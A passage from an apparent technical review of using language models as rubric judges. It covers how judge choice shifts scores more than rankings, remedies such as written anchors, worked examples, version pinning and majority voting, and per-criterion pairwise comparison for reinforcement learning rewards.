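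Changing the judge tends to affect scores more than rankings. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two judges check the same 81,469 items in research reports by ten AI agents. One answered "yes" on 56% of items and the other on 48%. The more lenient judge separated 36 pairs of agents by more than a point, and the stricter judge reversed the order of only one of those pairs. The scores differed more in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), where GPT-6 Sol gave Claude Haiku 4.5's first submissions an average of 0% and Haiku itself gave them 54%, yet the graders often agreed on which work was better.

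### Remedies and their evidence

Written anchors describe what each verdict or level requires. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend describing observable behaviour, such as "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources", rather than a judgment such as "demonstrates excellent research". They take this advice from educational measurement and do not test it separately. Vague anchors are not enough. Luna was still far harsher than the human raters when it used the ELLIPSE scales, which refer to "many" and "some" errors. Zhang and colleagues checked their judges by requesting each verdict under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions and counting how many stayed the same. The same check is one way to find vague criteria.

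Worked examples show the judge where the threshold is. *Autorubric* can add responses with known verdicts to the prompt, balanced between "met" and "not met" so that the judge does not infer that one answer is more common. With five examples, accuracy on 819 RiceChem verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. If those 86 changes were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but many come from the same students' answers, so Rao and Callison-Burch present the gain as descriptive only.

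The benefit of including examples varied between judges. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing three examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single run. The tests did not measure whether examples made the judge's standard vary less between calls.

Even with five examples, accuracy ranged from 96.9% on one RiceChem criterion to 15.6% on another, which gives credit when an answer "partially explains" the link between two kinds of energy. The judge gave credit on the second criterion far more often than the human graders did, possibly because of the rubric's design rather than leniency. The rubric has a separate criterion for a full explanation, worth about twice as much, and the graders seem to have treated the two as alternatives. A judge given only the "partially explains" criterion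 has no basis to reject a full explanation. If that caused the disagreement, clarifying the criterion would help more than making the judge stricter.

Examples suit rubrics that a developer uses repeatedly. Many training rubrics apply to a single prompt, for which no labelled responses exist.

Fixing the model version prevents updates from changing the judge, but its verdicts can still vary between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, mostly on pairs of answers. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed between two runs, depending on the judge and benchmark. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found that rerunning a fixed version of GPT-4.1 changed the outcome on 21.2% of 500 prompts but moved the total score by only about one point. Such changes largely average out over a whole benchmark, but less so over a response group,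 which may have only eight members.

Providers also withdraw versions, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. He therefore suggests keeping a fixed set of essays and scoring them with both the old and the new version. Twenty essays would be enough to detect four of his five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest would take about 100. A developer can then correct the scores by subtracting each judge's average offset. With the offset estimated from 100 human-scored essays, this reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, and with ten essays it reduced the error to 167. The correction matters for absolute scores but not for GRPO.

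A majority vote over repeated calls reduces random variation but does not remove a stable bias. If a judge answers "met" 95% of the time, a vote of three independent calls gives "met" 99% of the time. If it wrongly answers "met" 70% of the time, the vote is wrong 78% of the time. In the chatbot test, voting over three or five calls to the same model raised Gemini's accuracy by at most 1.1 points, lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points and raised Llama's by 2.1 to 5.4 points.

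Developers can save money by repeating only the calls where the probability of "met" is near 50%. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the classifier Jev five times on RiceChem and found that about 3% of its verdicts changed. Every verdict that changed had an average probability of "met" between 40% and 60%. Using that probability as the score, instead of rounding it to a verdict, would also keep a tiny change in probability from changing the score by a whole criterion.

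### Comparing responses on one criterion

The judge can also compare two responses directly, so that both face the same standard. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani and colleagues have the judge compare responses on one criterion at a time, and each response's reward is its share of wins. Only the ranking affects the rewards, so a strict judge and a lenient judge produce the same rewards if they rank the responses the same way.

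Switching to absolute scores, while still adding criteria one at a time, lowered the trained model's win rate over its untrained version from 73.9% to 55.7% on the fiction benchmark. The difference was much smaller on HealthBench, with gains of 14.6% and 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria are easier to verify, so absolute scores already work well there.

They also argue that a verdict over all criteria dilutes the information about any one of them. Let Δ be the difference in quality between two responses on one criterion. If the judge looks only at that criterion, the model for its choice is

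probability of preferring the first response = σ(βΔ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β is the judge's sensitivity. If the judge instead gives one overall preference, and the criterion has a share α of the total weight, Δ enters as αΔ, plus the differences on all other criteria. Fisher information measures how precisely an outcome reveals Δ, and it depends on the square of the slope. For close comparisons, the overall preference therefore carries only α² as much information about Δ. With ten equally weighted criteria, that is one hundredth.

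This argument is against using a single overall verdict, not against joint scoring, which returns a verdict on every criterion. It also concerns information about one criterion, while a reward combines them all. In the same model, with equal weights and close comparisons, ten calls on ten criteria measure the overall difference ten times as precisely as one overall comparison, so the two methods give the same precision per call.

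Eight responses form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on ten criteria takes 280 calls. Scoring each response takes 80 calls in total if the criteria are judged separately, or eight if they are judged together. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a tournament could reduce the number of comparison calls.

Comparisons are also noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges changed about 14% of their preferences on average when they repeated a comparison. They never changed on many questions, but GPT-4.1 mini's rate reached 56% on one. If all eight responses leave out the dose, a judge that must choose a winner will also reward some more than others when their rewards should be equal. For a criterion with such a clear threshold, it is better to mark all eight "not met".
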